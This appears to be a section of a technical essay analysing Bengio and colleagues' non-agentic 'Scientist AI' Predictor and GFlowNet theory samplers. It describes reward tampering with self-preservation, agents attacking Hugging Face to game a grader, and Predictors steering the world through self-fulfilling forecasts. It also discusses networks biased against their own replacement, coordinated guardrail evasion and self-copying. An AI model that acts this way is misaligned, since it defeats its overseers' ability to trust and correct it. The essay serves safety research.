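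### The same update, on average

Two training methods can share an optimum and still move a network towards it by different routes. For agency the route may matter, since training could produce different networks with the same outputs. On this point the strongest result comes from Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*. They considered training on paths drawn from the current sampler, known as on-policy training, and proved that

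gradient of KL(P_F, P_B) = ½ × average gradient of the trajectory-balance loss

Here P_B stands for the target distribution over whole paths, R(x) × P_B(path | x) / Z. The gradients are with respect to the forward policy's parameters, and the average is over paths sampled from the forward policy. Whitammer and colleagues had already derived a simpler version, for a fixed backward policy, in an appendix to the paper that introduced trajectory balance.

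Tiapkin and colleagues show that a policy's expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses equals log Z minus this same divergence. On-policy trajectory balance therefore changes the forward policy, on average, in the direction that raises this total, which is a policy gradient in reinforcement learning. The divergence over paths is at least as large as the divergence over finished theories, so a policy whose expected total is close to the maximum must sample theories from a distribution close to the posterior.

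In on-policy training, the learned estimate of Z works as a baseline, a number that reinforcement learning subtracts from returns to make updates less noisy. For the sampler that outputs A 98% of the time, the average log residual is 0.42 when the estimate of Z is correct. If the estimate drifts from 10 to about 6.5, every residual falls by 0.42, but the average update to the policy stays the same because a constant added to every path's residual cancels out.

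When the sampler is perfect and Z is correct, the baseline makes every path's residual zero, so samples don't change the network. Without the baseline, every path would have a coefficient of −2.30, and each sample would change the network even though the changes average to zero.

The gradient result for trajectory balance applies only to the forward policy's parameters. The on-policy gradient for the backward policy's parameters follows a different objective. The result also doesn't hold in general when training paths are sampled from anything other than the current forward policy. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) places the on-policy result within a wider family of losses corresponding to other measures of mismatch.

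### When the rewards themselves change

The theorem requires a fixed backward policy because that policy defines the step rewards. If the network also learns its backward policy, the rewards change during training. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) extends the theorem to construction graphs with loops but keeps this condition.

Keeping the backward policy fixed is a restriction, since learning it often speeds up training. In *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024) first adjust the backward policy to make the forward policy's recent paths more likely, then improve the forward policy under the resulting rewards, and repeat. Each forward update is a step of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, but on a slightly different problem from the last.

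The changing rewards don't alter the target distribution over theories, because the backward policy only affects how each theory's score is divided among the routes that lead to it. A learned backward policy therefore makes the comparison with reinforcement learning less exact, but it lends little support to the claim that the sampler isn't pursuing reward.

### What the redescription settles about agency

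With a fixed backward policy, then, we can describe a theory sampler as maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. This doesn't show that the sampler has a goal, because the same kind of description fits any random device whose outcomes all have positive probability. For example, a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time maximizes expected reward plus entropy if the reward for each face is the logarithm of that face's probability.

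The sampler differs from a die because it was trained, with updates that push towards reward plus entropy. Describing matching as reinforcement learning therefore matters for judging whether the sampler is safe. If reward gradients tend to produce networks with goals of their own, whatever the reward measures and however heavily the objective weights entropy, then on-policy matching should too. If instead the form of the matching loss made a network safe, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with the corrected rewards would also be safe, so we can't decide between these views by what the objective is called.

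The same sampler can also be described without reward-seeking. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) relates the flows to the values of a policy that moves at random. Suppose a builder can pick A, B or C in a single move. The average score under a uniform random policy is 10/3, and multiplying by the three choices gives the total flow of 10. Sampling each choice in proportion to its score then yields the posterior. This account starts from tree-shaped graphs and only requires evaluating a policy, not searching for a better one. So "reward-seeker" is one of several correct descriptions of the mathematics.

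A system trained to match a distribution can still be agentic. *SkillFlow*, for example, applies a GFlowNet objective to agentic orchestration, the coordination of AI agents working on a task.

Matching still differs from ordinary reward maximization because its optimum is the posterior rather than theory A alone, so the sampler keeps the 30% warning about liver damage. But this depends on the entropy weight and the step rewards, and changing either changes the distribution.

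Matching can also learn from paths that the current sampler didn't choose. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that flow matching learns the correct distribution from any sufficiently broad source of paths, provided that the network can represent the solution and training finds it. Standard variational methods, which fit q by minimizing a divergence directly, need to reweight such paths. Whitammer and colleagues found that this reweighting can make the updates very noisy. The ability to learn from such paths without reweighting distinguishes matching from those methods and from plain policy gradients, but not from reinforcement learning in general, since path consistency learning and soft Q-learning have it too.

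The remaining difference is what the policy acts on. *GFlowNet Foundations* contrasts the usual reinforcement learning setting, where an agent acts in an unknown external world, with internal actions whose effects are known in advance. A theory sampler's actions are internal, since its states are partly built theories and its moves add claims or stop. Describing its training as reinforcement learning gives it rewards for those moves and for the finished theory's score, but not for what a laboratory later does with the theory.

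## Which pressure toward agency does posterior matching remove?

A network trained to output only the best-scoring theory, like one trained to match the posterior, gets no reward for what a laboratory later does with its theories, because the score is calculated from stored data. A designer can use such a score with either matching or maximizing. The proposed theory samplers combine matching with a stored-data score, which makes the two properties easy to confuse, but separating them gives four cases.

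| | Score computed from stored data | Score depends on effects in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Samples theories with their posterior probabilities | Samples plans in proportion to how well they work |
| Maximizing | Finds the single most probable theory | Finds the plan that works best |

Training creates pressure to steer the world if the score depends on effects in the world, but not if the score is computed from stored data. This is true whether the network matches the score or maximizes it. Matching only removes a maximizing network's freedom to choose among equally good answers.

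### Scores computed from stored data

Suppose a laboratory will buy its theory-finding group more computers if the group reports theory B, but not if it reports theory A. A network trained to maximize the score gets 6 for A and 3 for B, and neither score depends on the computers. If some version of the network favoured B to get the computers, training would push it back toward A.

The same reasoning applies to matching. Reporting B more than 30% of the time raises the loss, no matter how many computers result. It is also not obvious that maximizing needs a stronger internal search than matching, since a sampler that gives A 60% of the samples has had to find B and C as well as A.

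All this assumes that the network can't alter how its score is calculated. A system with access to the computer that runs the scoring program might change the program, which AI researchers call reward tampering. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal way to maximize reward wherever it is feasible. Matching gives little protection against tampering. If a tampered theory gets a score of a million while A, B and C keep their total of 10, a perfect matching sampler outputs the tampered theory 99.999% of the time. Current samplers are safe from this because they can only add arrows to a graph. If theories were programs that the scorer had to run, a theory could in principle interfere with its own score.

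Matching on stored data can also produce agent-like behaviour with no reward at all. A language model is first trained to match the distribution of human text, a fixed dataset full of people pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that models pick up human drives this way, and they argue that later training on human approval makes the problem worse. Their remedy is to change what the network matches. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data record only that the company made this statement on a particular date, and the network must separately estimate the probability that the product is safe, using all the evidence. A sampler of causal graphs cannot imitate a person, but a sampler of ordinary-language theories about human affairs would need some safeguard of this kind.

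### Matching a score that depends on the world

Suppose the developer scores each theory by the funding it attracts after publication, and A, B and C attract 1, 3 and 6 million dollars. A perfect matching sampler outputs C 60% of the time, although C is the least probable of the three on the evidence. Its theories attract 4.6 million dollars on average, compared with 3.3 million for a sampler that picks at random and 6 million for a maximizer. The matching sampler outputs C most often because of what people do once they have it, which is what it means for a theory sampler to be goal-directed.

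Steering that looks mild with three theories can be almost complete in a large space. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible plans work. A working plan scores 1 and a failing plan scores 0.0001, since scores have to be positive. Picking at random finds a working plan 0.1% of the time. A sampler that picks plans in proportion to their scores finds one 91% of the time, because the working plans' scores total 1,000 and the failing plans' scores total only about 100. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system shows the statistical signature of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. This sampler comes close to fitting that description, and it comes closer if the developer squares the scores, which raises the success rate to 99.999%.

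Matching can steer weakly too. If only one plan in a billion works, the failures' scores total about 100,000, and the sampler succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. Compared with random choice, matching multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of a success's score to a failure's, which is 10,000 here. A maximizer has no such limit. But the designer controls that ratio, and cubing the scores raises the success rate to 99.9%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 proposal that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers.

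*SkillFlow* shows that matching can build a capable agent. Its agent, called the Supervisor, is a language model with 9 billion parameters whose tasks include buying products on a simulated shopping site and fixing software bugs. At each step, the Supervisor writes some reasoning, then draws on a stored piece of advice, takes an action or declares the task finished. A second model, which stays fixed during training, carries out the Supervisor's choices and reports the results. The reward is a score for how well the task turned out, plus a small constant to keep it positive. A modified trajectory-balance loss trains the Supervisor to choose successful sequences of actions more often, aiming to make each sequence's probability proportional to a power of its reward.

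The developers also trained a version that replaces the matching loss with GRPO, a common reward-maximizing algorithm for language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed.

| Task | Language model alone | Trained with GRPO | Trained with the matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a simulated site (WebShop) | 32.0 | 82.0 | 93.8 |
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 48.3 | 82.8 | 96.1 |
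| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 17.2 | 40.6 | 52.3 |

The developers produced these results themselves and gave no error ranges for this comparison. They argue that reward maximization settles on one strategy, while distribution matching keeps several successful ones available in case a tool changes or a task looks unfamiliar. If they are right, the variety that makes matching attractive for science also makes an agent harder to stop with a single obstacle.

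The *SkillFlow* loss doesn't guarantee that the Supervisor samples sequences of actions in proportion to reward raised to a power. Each history of actions has only one possible predecessor, so the backward probability in ordinary trajectory balance would be 1. *SkillFlow* replaces it with a learned probability for each action, calculated after the result is known. At zero loss, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the powered reward times the product of these learned probabilities, so it matches the powered reward alone only if that product is the same for every sequence. Either way, the behavior the Supervisor learns depends on how its actions affect the shop or the software.

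The GRPO version is an example of the remaining case, in which training maximizes a score that depends on the world. Most worries about AI agents concern systems of this kind. Lu and Bengio recount how, in 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to calculate the secret codes they were supposed to obtain by breaking into software. The agents then attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that their answers would look legitimate. It isn't clear from this account which part of the agents' training led to the attack. But matching also favors an attack that raises the score, in proportion to the size of the increase.

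A sampler trained only on stored data can still produce plans for influencing the world if someone asks for them. Suppose a cautious plan for a drug trial is four times as common as a reckless one, but the cautious plan succeeds 10% of the time and the reckless one 80%. If asked which plan was used in a trial that succeeded, a perfect sampler answers "reckless" two times out of three. This matches the correct distribution, and the goal comes from the question. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build an agent around their Predictor, but they want the agent's goals to be written in ordinary code outside the network, where people can inspect them.

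### What a unique solution adds

Matching does more than stored data alone when several answers are equally good. If A and B both score 6, a maximizing network might report whichever will bring the laboratory more computers. Its reward is 6 either way, so training neither removes nor encourages this habit, and the network would have to acquire it by accident or from some other part of its training. Matching rules the habit out, because A and B must each make up 6/13 of the samples regardless of what the laboratory would do with them.

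Bengio and colleagues emphasize this property in their 2025 proposal. Apart from one special case, only one output distribution gives a GFlowNet loss of exactly zero, and they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. They contrast this with agents trained on reward, which may need a lot of computing power before they discover a high-reward strategy, such as tampering, that their designers never wanted.

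A unique solution is not necessarily harmless. The sampler that matches funding also has a unique solution, in which it outputs C 60% of the time. Maximizing can have a unique solution too. With scores of 6, 3 and 1, the maximizing network always outputs A. Matching guarantees a unique output distribution, though not a unique network, for any set of positive scores, including tied ones.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the loss rises above zero. Suppose A and B are tied, but a network shifts some of B's samples to A. The KL divergence from the posterior is 0.64 if the network moves all of B's share, 0.022 if it moves 10 percentage points and 0.005 if it moves 5. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so training corrects a large bias strongly and a slight one only weakly. If the bias appears on only one dataset in a thousand, the average divergence is a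 thousand times smaller still.

The special case that Bengio and colleagues mention arises when a conditional probability is undefined. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(answer | condition) = P(answer and condition) / P(condition)

A conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes 0/0 when the condition has probability zero. For example, theory A contains the causal claim p, C contains q, and B contains both. None of the three allows both claims to be false, so the posterior doesn't define the probability of liver damage in that case. The network can output any value without departing from the posterior, and a hidden preference could determine which value it outputs.

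The authors call such cases avoidable. Here, one could add a fourth theory in which neither claim holds, with a score of, say, 0.01. The condition then has a probability of about 0.1%, and the fourth theory determines the answer. In practice, a network might see so few questions about such an improbable condition that its answer stays almost as unconstrained as before. As a partial remedy, the 2026 paper requires that questions bearing on safety get a substantial share of the weight in training.

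### Requirements for a disinterested Predictor

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues separate the form of the objective from the source of the score and impose a requirement on each. Their Predictor, Q, takes a question and returns a probability. Training must minimize a quantity J for which

J(posterior) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

The authors write that the unique-solution property isn't enough to prevent unintended agency in practice, because even if the objective has the right minimum, the training procedure could favour some networks for their effects along the way. They therefore add a second requirement, consequence-invariant training. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not reward or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are actual,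 predicted or desired.

The rule about saved versions covers selection after training. Suppose a company trains ten copies of the Predictor on stored data, releases them all for a month and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. Although the copies received no feedback from the world during training, the company used such feedback to choose among them. This would give an advantage to a copy whose forecasts tended to make themselves true.

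The paper specifies what the objective must achieve but doesn't name GFlowNets as the objective. A footnote cites the 2022 sampler of causal graphs as an early implementation. Trajectory balance can meet the first requirement, but only if training also covers the paths that the current sampler never takes.

Training a GFlowNet on its own samples is still compatible with the ban on consequences, because those samples go only to a scoring program and no one reacts to them before the network's next update. The ban is meant to exclude a loop in which people receive the network's answers and their reactions change the network.

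Forecasts need extra care because the network could make forecasting easier by distorting its beliefs about the past. If B makes liver damage hard to predict, for example, the network could lower its forecasting errors by doubting B. The authors describe one way to prevent this. The network learns its explanations from the stored data and derives its forecasts from those explanations, but the training program keeps forecast errors from changing the explanations. The authors haven't yet shown that this arrangement satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

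Lu and Bengio argue that the Predictor can forecast a change in the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training objective. They conclude that the design removes the Predictor's incentive to manipulate people or gain influence. This fairly describes the training signal, but it doesn't establish that the trained network has no such tendency. The 2026 paper gives a separate argument for that claim, which is that dangerous Predictors are rare.

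### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can still steer the world if its reward depends on what happens after it publishes. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if customers stay calm and a 98% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever the published chance of failure is above 50%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% are both correct once published, but the outcome is more predictable after a forecast of 98%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, the average penalty is 0.50 for publishing 20% and 0.10 for publishing 98%. The forecaster would therefore learn to publish 98%, causing a panic in which the bank would probably fail.

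The forecaster in this example matches probabilities perfectly. The problem comes from scoring it on a future it helped bring about.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Each question then has an answer that doesn't depend on whether the forecast is published. For the bank, that answer is 20%, which happens to be correct after publication too. In other cases, publishing the forecast can make it inaccurate. If regulators would rescue the bank as soon as they saw a high estimate, the system might correctly predict a 90% chance of failure without a forecast, and publishing that figure might lower the chance to 10%. People may still want that warning. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of the system as a guardrail to withhold predictions likely to influence,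 say, an election.

The 2026 design treats publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. Bengio and colleagues write do(publish q) for the act of publishing the probability q, to distinguish it from merely learning that someone published it. A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(failure | do(publish q))

For the bank, both 20% and 98% satisfy the equation. For the bank that regulators would rescue, there may be no forecast that satisfies it. These problems don't affect the training target, because the Predictor only has to predict what would happen if someone published a given number, and there is one correct answer for each number.

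The system still has to choose which number to release, and that choice has consequences. In the proposed design, the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the network, must make the choice using explicit criteria that people can audit. It might release the consistent forecast with the lower probability of harm, 20% in this case. If no forecast is consistent, it can release the one that comes closest.

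### Shuffling the future

The proposed way to define having no stake in the outcome mathematically is to relabel the future and see whether the Predictor's answers follow the labels. Each complete history that the world might have has a prior probability. A shuffle rearranges these histories without changing the past or the prior. For example, if a fair draw next year will decide whether the northern or the southern laboratory gets a grant, one shuffle swaps the two results and leaves everything before the draw unchanged.

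Write σ for a shuffle, y for a possible answer and x for the condition in the question. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle that turns one allowed question into another. For the draw, it must give both laboratories 50%. If it gave the northern one 60%, swapping the labels would change its answer.

The posterior always passes. With D for the stored data,

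P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy and σx and D) / P(σx and D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

The first and last steps follow from the definition of conditional probability. The middle step holds because D belongs to the past, which the shuffle does not change, and because the shuffle preserves prior probabilities.

An objective that rewards outcomes fails the same test. Suppose training favours Predictors whose published answers lead to the northern laboratory getting the grant. If two equally probable futures were swapped, the same rule would favour the other laboratory, so the objective changes under the shuffle. Bengio and colleagues use this argument to link the plain ban on consequence signals to the mathematical definition, but they leave the exact relationship between the two for future work.

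A Predictor that answers 50% to everything passes the test, so passing isn't evidence of good forecasting. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail, because its random errors won't be symmetrical. The authors therefore impose the condition on the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike, rather than on the network at every step. They concede that this condition would be hard to check from a network's answers alone.

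### Steering a random walk

In one example, accuracy offers no protection. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, except that it can't go below 25% or above 75%, so any forecast within that range is self-fulfilling.

A forecaster could use this to move the marker to +10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step right whenever the marker is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the marker would drift right by half a step per move, reach 10 after about 20 moves on average and then stay near it. Every forecast would be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that always announced 50% and let the marker wander would be perfectly calibrated too.

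The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right in all the future randomness and in the published forecasts. It preserves the prior because the authors assume that, beforehand, all possible published forecasts are equally likely. Invariance under the mirror requires

Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z)

so the forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 100%, and the forecast at zero must be 50%. The table gives the forecast of a step to the right under three ways of steering.

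| Position | Toward +10 | Toward the nearer of +10 and −10 | Toward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| +15 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Steering toward +10 breaks the rule at −5 and +5, where the forecasts add up to 150%, and also at zero. No invariant Predictor can bring the marker to +10 from every starting point. It can pull toward +10 on the right only if it pulls equally hard toward −10 on the left, so it can't be biased toward either one.

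Steering toward zero satisfies the invariance condition at every position, because the mirror leaves zero where it is and a preference for zero looks the same before and after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't prevent steering toward such a target. The steering can be strong. An unguided marker is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 moves, whereas a marker steered toward zero with these forecasts spends about 93% of its time within two steps of zero. If zero represented a real state, such as the laboratory keeping its present equipment, an invariant Predictor could keep the world in that state while remaining perfectly accurate.

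More symmetry would give more protection. In a second example, the authors put the marker on a circle and add a random offset at the start, so every position is equally likely. The shuffles now include rotations, which leave no position fixed, so an invariant Predictor can't drive the marker toward any particular position. The protection a real Predictor would get depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, which the authors don't analyse. A preference between two outcomes that the evidence makes unequally likely is harder to rule out, because swapping them would change the probabilities.

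This result also depends on the prior. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the published forecasts steering the marker toward +10, the mirror would no longer have preserved the prior. The steering forecasts would then have been the posterior's forecasts, and the Predictor that gave them would have counted as consequence-invariant.

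## Could an agent still appear in the network or in the theories it samples?

Training on stored data doesn't reward a theory sampler for steering the world, but the sampler might do so anyway. The network could pick up a preference that never raised its loss. Or the network could be harmless but accurately sample a theory that contains an agent. Better training may remove the hidden preference but won't remove the agent from the theory.

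### Looking ahead while building a theory

A theory sampler has to look ahead to the theories each move could lead to. In the running example, the network should pick claim p first 75% of the time, a figure that depends on the scores of theories A and B, which it has not built yet. The flow through a half-built theory is the sum of the rewards of all the complete theories reachable from it, with each theory's reward divided among the routes that lead to it. Trajectory balance doesn't require the network to output these flows, but the correct move probabilities still depend on them.

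The correct probability of drawing a given arrow first depends on a sum over the scores of all causal graphs that contain it. With only ten variables, there are more than 10^18 such graphs, so the network needs shortcuts. It may learn rules of thumb about which arrows tend to belong in good graphs, or to try out several continuations internally and compare them.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this kind of internal search an inner optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worry that one may arise when nobody wants it, and that its objective may differ from the training objective. They suggest that preventing inner optimizers, if someone finds a way, may be better than trying to give them the right objectives. They call their work speculative.

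An inner search over theories isn't dangerous if it ends at the finished theory. To steer the world, the network would have to predict who will read the theory and what they will do next, and use those predictions to choose its moves. It could learn to predict this from data about people and laboratories. But training on stored data doesn't reward using the predictions this way, because each training case ends when a program has scored the theory.

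Training would reward an agent if, for example, the network's theories decided which experiments a laboratory ran and the results became training data for the same network. Theories that led to easily explained data would then lower the network's later losses. Bengio and colleagues allow such results only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run.

A longer lookahead could also arise without any reward. If the training datasets are unrelated, a network searching for theories that score well on the current dataset makes the same moves as one searching for theories that lead to high scores from now on. Their moves would differ only in use, when one theory would bring the network easier data than another. Searching for the best theory of the current dataset is harmless and takes less computation, since the network doesn't have to model the laboratory. This is some reason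 to expect the network to learn that search instead.

The Predictor in the 2026 design also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out plans that depend on a record of earlier steps. It could still follow a fixed rule, such as underrating theory B whenever the data include a statement that B would lead to the network's replacement.

### Starting from a network trained on human text

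A pretrained language model already has much of what an untrained sampler would need to become an agent. It can predict how people respond to what they read, and it has learned from a vast number of descriptions of people pursuing goals. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal carries this risk because it fine-tunes an existing frontier model as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues rule out such a model as the starting point for their 2026 Predictor, but they would like to see experiments testing whether fine-tuning one with their objective makes it safer and better at reasoning.

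Fine-tuning with a matching loss might not remove habits learned in pretraining. If a pretrained network underrates theories that could lead to its replacement, and none of the fine-tuning datasets mention replacement, the habit does not affect the loss.

The 2026 Predictor would still learn from human text. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that training on human data again produces a model that can play a malicious character. The design partly addresses this objection by recording text as "someone wrote X", so the network learns to explain a malicious person's words instead of continuing them.

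But the network can still continue a malicious character's words. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Predictor keeps all of a language model's ability to predict text, because a user could in principle ask how probable each next word is. By asking this repeatedly, someone could reconstruct what the character would say. The character would then appear only because a user asked for it. This is safer than having it appear by default, but it doesn't protect against misuse.

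### The rarity argument

Bengio's main reason for optimism is that dangerous networks are rare. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk, defines an agentic system as one that achieves its goals robustly, despite chance events and opponents. He illustrates this with the game of Go. Suppose that against a reasonable opponent only one move in 100 is good, and that a player must find about 100 good moves to win. A player who moves at random succeeds with probability

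0.01^100 = 10^−200

Bengio proposes the logarithm of this number, here about 664 bits, as a score for agency. The laws of physics score zero because they don't aim at anything. As the score rises, the share of all possible predictors that bias their answers to bring something about shrinks exponentially. He concludes that training towards the posterior is very unlikely to pick such a predictor by chance.

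However, the rarity argument works only for properties that the loss doesn't help training find. Networks that predict well are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them, just as it finds networks that play Go well. It finds them by using the loss to choose changes that bring the network closer to good performance.

### Comparing networks with equal loss

Bengio and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing dangerous Predictors only with other Predictors that have about the same loss. Their theorem concerns a Predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of that event, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

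A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its guarded answers over the whole deployment multiplies the odds of the event by more than a chosen factor, compared with releasing nothing. If the factor is 2 and the odds would otherwise be 1 in 10,000, a dangerous Predictor raises them above 2 in 10,000. These odds are calculated from the true posterior, not from the Predictor's own estimates. Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor, a dangerous one usually has to underestimate the harm many times, in a coordinated way.

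The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The Predictors that random initialization can produce are grouped into narrow bands of nearly equal loss, and R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If C_bad is 10, a band in which one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous at initialization can have at most ten in a trillion after training.

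The invented numbers below show how the bound works. The dangerous fractions are per trillion Predictors.

| Band | Dangerous at initialization | Dangerous after training | Share of trained Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 | 5 | 10% |
| Low loss | 4 | 40 | 90% |

R_shell is 4 per trillion and C_bad is 10, so the bound is 40 per trillion. The actual probability is the weighted average, 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40, or 36.5 per trillion. The proof in the 2026 paper is the same calculation for any number of bands.

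This answers the objection about competent networks. Training finds these networks by moving from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, and C_bad excludes that movement. Within a band, all Predictors fit the target about equally well, so lowering the loss doesn't favor the dangerous ones.

### The assumption about training

The theorem assumes that training doesn't increase the dangerous fraction by more than a factor of C_bad, but it requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad were as large as 1/R_shell, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The safety claim therefore depends on the argument that C_bad is small.

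Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal about the effects of deployment, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This would happen only if some feature that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients, were correlated with danger.

Training is more likely to find some networks than others with the same loss. For example, the samplers that Whitammer and colleagues trained on a grid tended to finish one axis before starting on the other, a harmless pattern that the target didn't require.

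Inner optimizers could provide the accidental correlation. Internal search may be an efficient way to reach low loss, in which case training would produce searching networks more often than their share of the band would suggest. A network with general planning machinery may also need only a small change to plan about the laboratory as well as the theory. If both are true, training would increase the dangerous fraction without any signal about consequences. Neither is established, but both are plausible enough that the lack of a direct signal doesn't settle how large C_bad is.

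Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by taking networks with matched losses and checking whether gradients or other features visible to training predict some measurable stand-in for danger. Accurate prediction would be a warning that C_bad may be large.

The paper offers a simpler result for readers who reject the assumption. If training converges to the posterior, and the posterior behind the guardrail is safe, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor at any particular stage of training.

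### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

The argument for a small R_shell depends on how many errors must occur together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 initially healthy users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

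Independence is a poor assumption for the networks that cause concern, because an agent with one goal makes all 10,000 errors for the same reason. By Bengio's count, winning 1,000 different games of Go takes about 664,000 bits, but one program of fixed length can play them all. Similarly, the rarity of a harmful goal may depend mostly on how much information it takes to add that goal to a competent network. Networks with such a goal could still be a tiny fraction of the total, but adding up the errors as if they were independent greatly overstates how rare they are.

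An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It represents a Predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each way of being wrong, and the vector's length represents the loss. All vectors in a band then have the same length and differ only in direction. In an example with 1,000 dimensions, 10 matter for the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if those 10 account for at least half of its vector's squared length. For a vector with a random direction, they account for 1% on average, and by the paper's formula the chance that they account for at least half is less than 1 in 10^350.

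The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With 25 dimensions instead of 1,000, the 10 harmful ones account for 40% of the squared length on average, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.77. Bengio and colleagues warn that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. A bias confined to rare datasets is close to flat, but training must give substantial weight to safety questions, which should make some of these biases more visible.

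The argument that R_shell is small also depends on where training starts. A Predictor whose answers all start near 50% is far from confidently calling a dangerous action safe. A pretrained language model doesn't start there, and a random sample of such models might contain many more that are dangerous. The argument would then be much weaker, although the inequality would still hold if its assumptions did.

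Nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Researchers could search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, and finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would only weakly support the claim, because dangerous Predictors could be far too rare or too well hidden for the search to find but still common enough to matter.

### Does the theorem cover a theory sampler?

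In the 2026 design, the Explainer is the component most like a theory sampler. It proposes statements for the Predictor to evaluate. The theorem covers only part of what the Explainer does. Bengio and colleagues state the theorem for the Predictor alone, but define the Predictor's answer to include any averaging over the Explainer's proposals. Suppose the Explainer kept omitting theory B, so that the estimated chance of liver damage fell from 30% to zero. If this led to the harmful event, that event would count under the theorem.

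The system may also show the Explainer's proposals directly to people, as an explanation alongside the answer. A reader might see the correct figure of 30% together with a selection of theories that always favours one laboratory's drug. The theorem assumes that the system releases only a probability or a refusal, so it doesn't cover the influence of the displayed theories. A stand-alone sampler that outputs theories would need its own definition of what makes it dangerous and a separate proof.

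A displayed theory could also mean something different to the network than to its reader. When asked which part of his programme might prove hard, Bengio said that the meaning of unobserved variables might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out. He suggested testing whether the network uses statements in the same sense as an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues add that drift is dangerous only if many misreadings favour the same harm, so here too they rely on the dangerous case being rare.

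### Does calling it a predictor make a difference?

A reader of the 2025 proposal raised a more basic objection in an online forum. The proposal distinguishes a goal-directed chess program from a classifier that has no goal. But a network trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as people called its classifications moves, even though relabelling the outputs changes nothing in the model.

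The objection is right that an output format can't show that a network is safe. Another participant replied that an agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it has to change them when people plan to respond differently. This suggests a test. Suppose a laboratory has been buying computers after reports of theory B, and announces that it will now buy them after reports of theory A instead. A sampler that chooses its outputs to get the computers bought will switch from favouring B to favouring A, while a sampler that matches the posterior will keep producing A, B and C in the same proportions. Similarly, a network that only rates chess moves will give the same ratings even if the player plans to choose the worst move.

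The same participant described agency as a spectrum. At one end are systems trained for years on an outcome such as a company's share price, and at the other are systems trained directly on their outputs. Agents seem much more likely at the share-price end. Another commenter pointed out that if training on outputs needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring some of the agency back. It may take experiments to find out whether this effect is larger than the reduction in agency from training on outputs.

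*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether a system that never acts can do good science. It argues that such a system can't learn which causal model is correct without making causal assumptions, and that laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. However, stored data can include experimental results, and Bengio and colleagues would let people or ordinary code outside the Predictor choose new experiments. This answers the objection about causation better than the one about competition.

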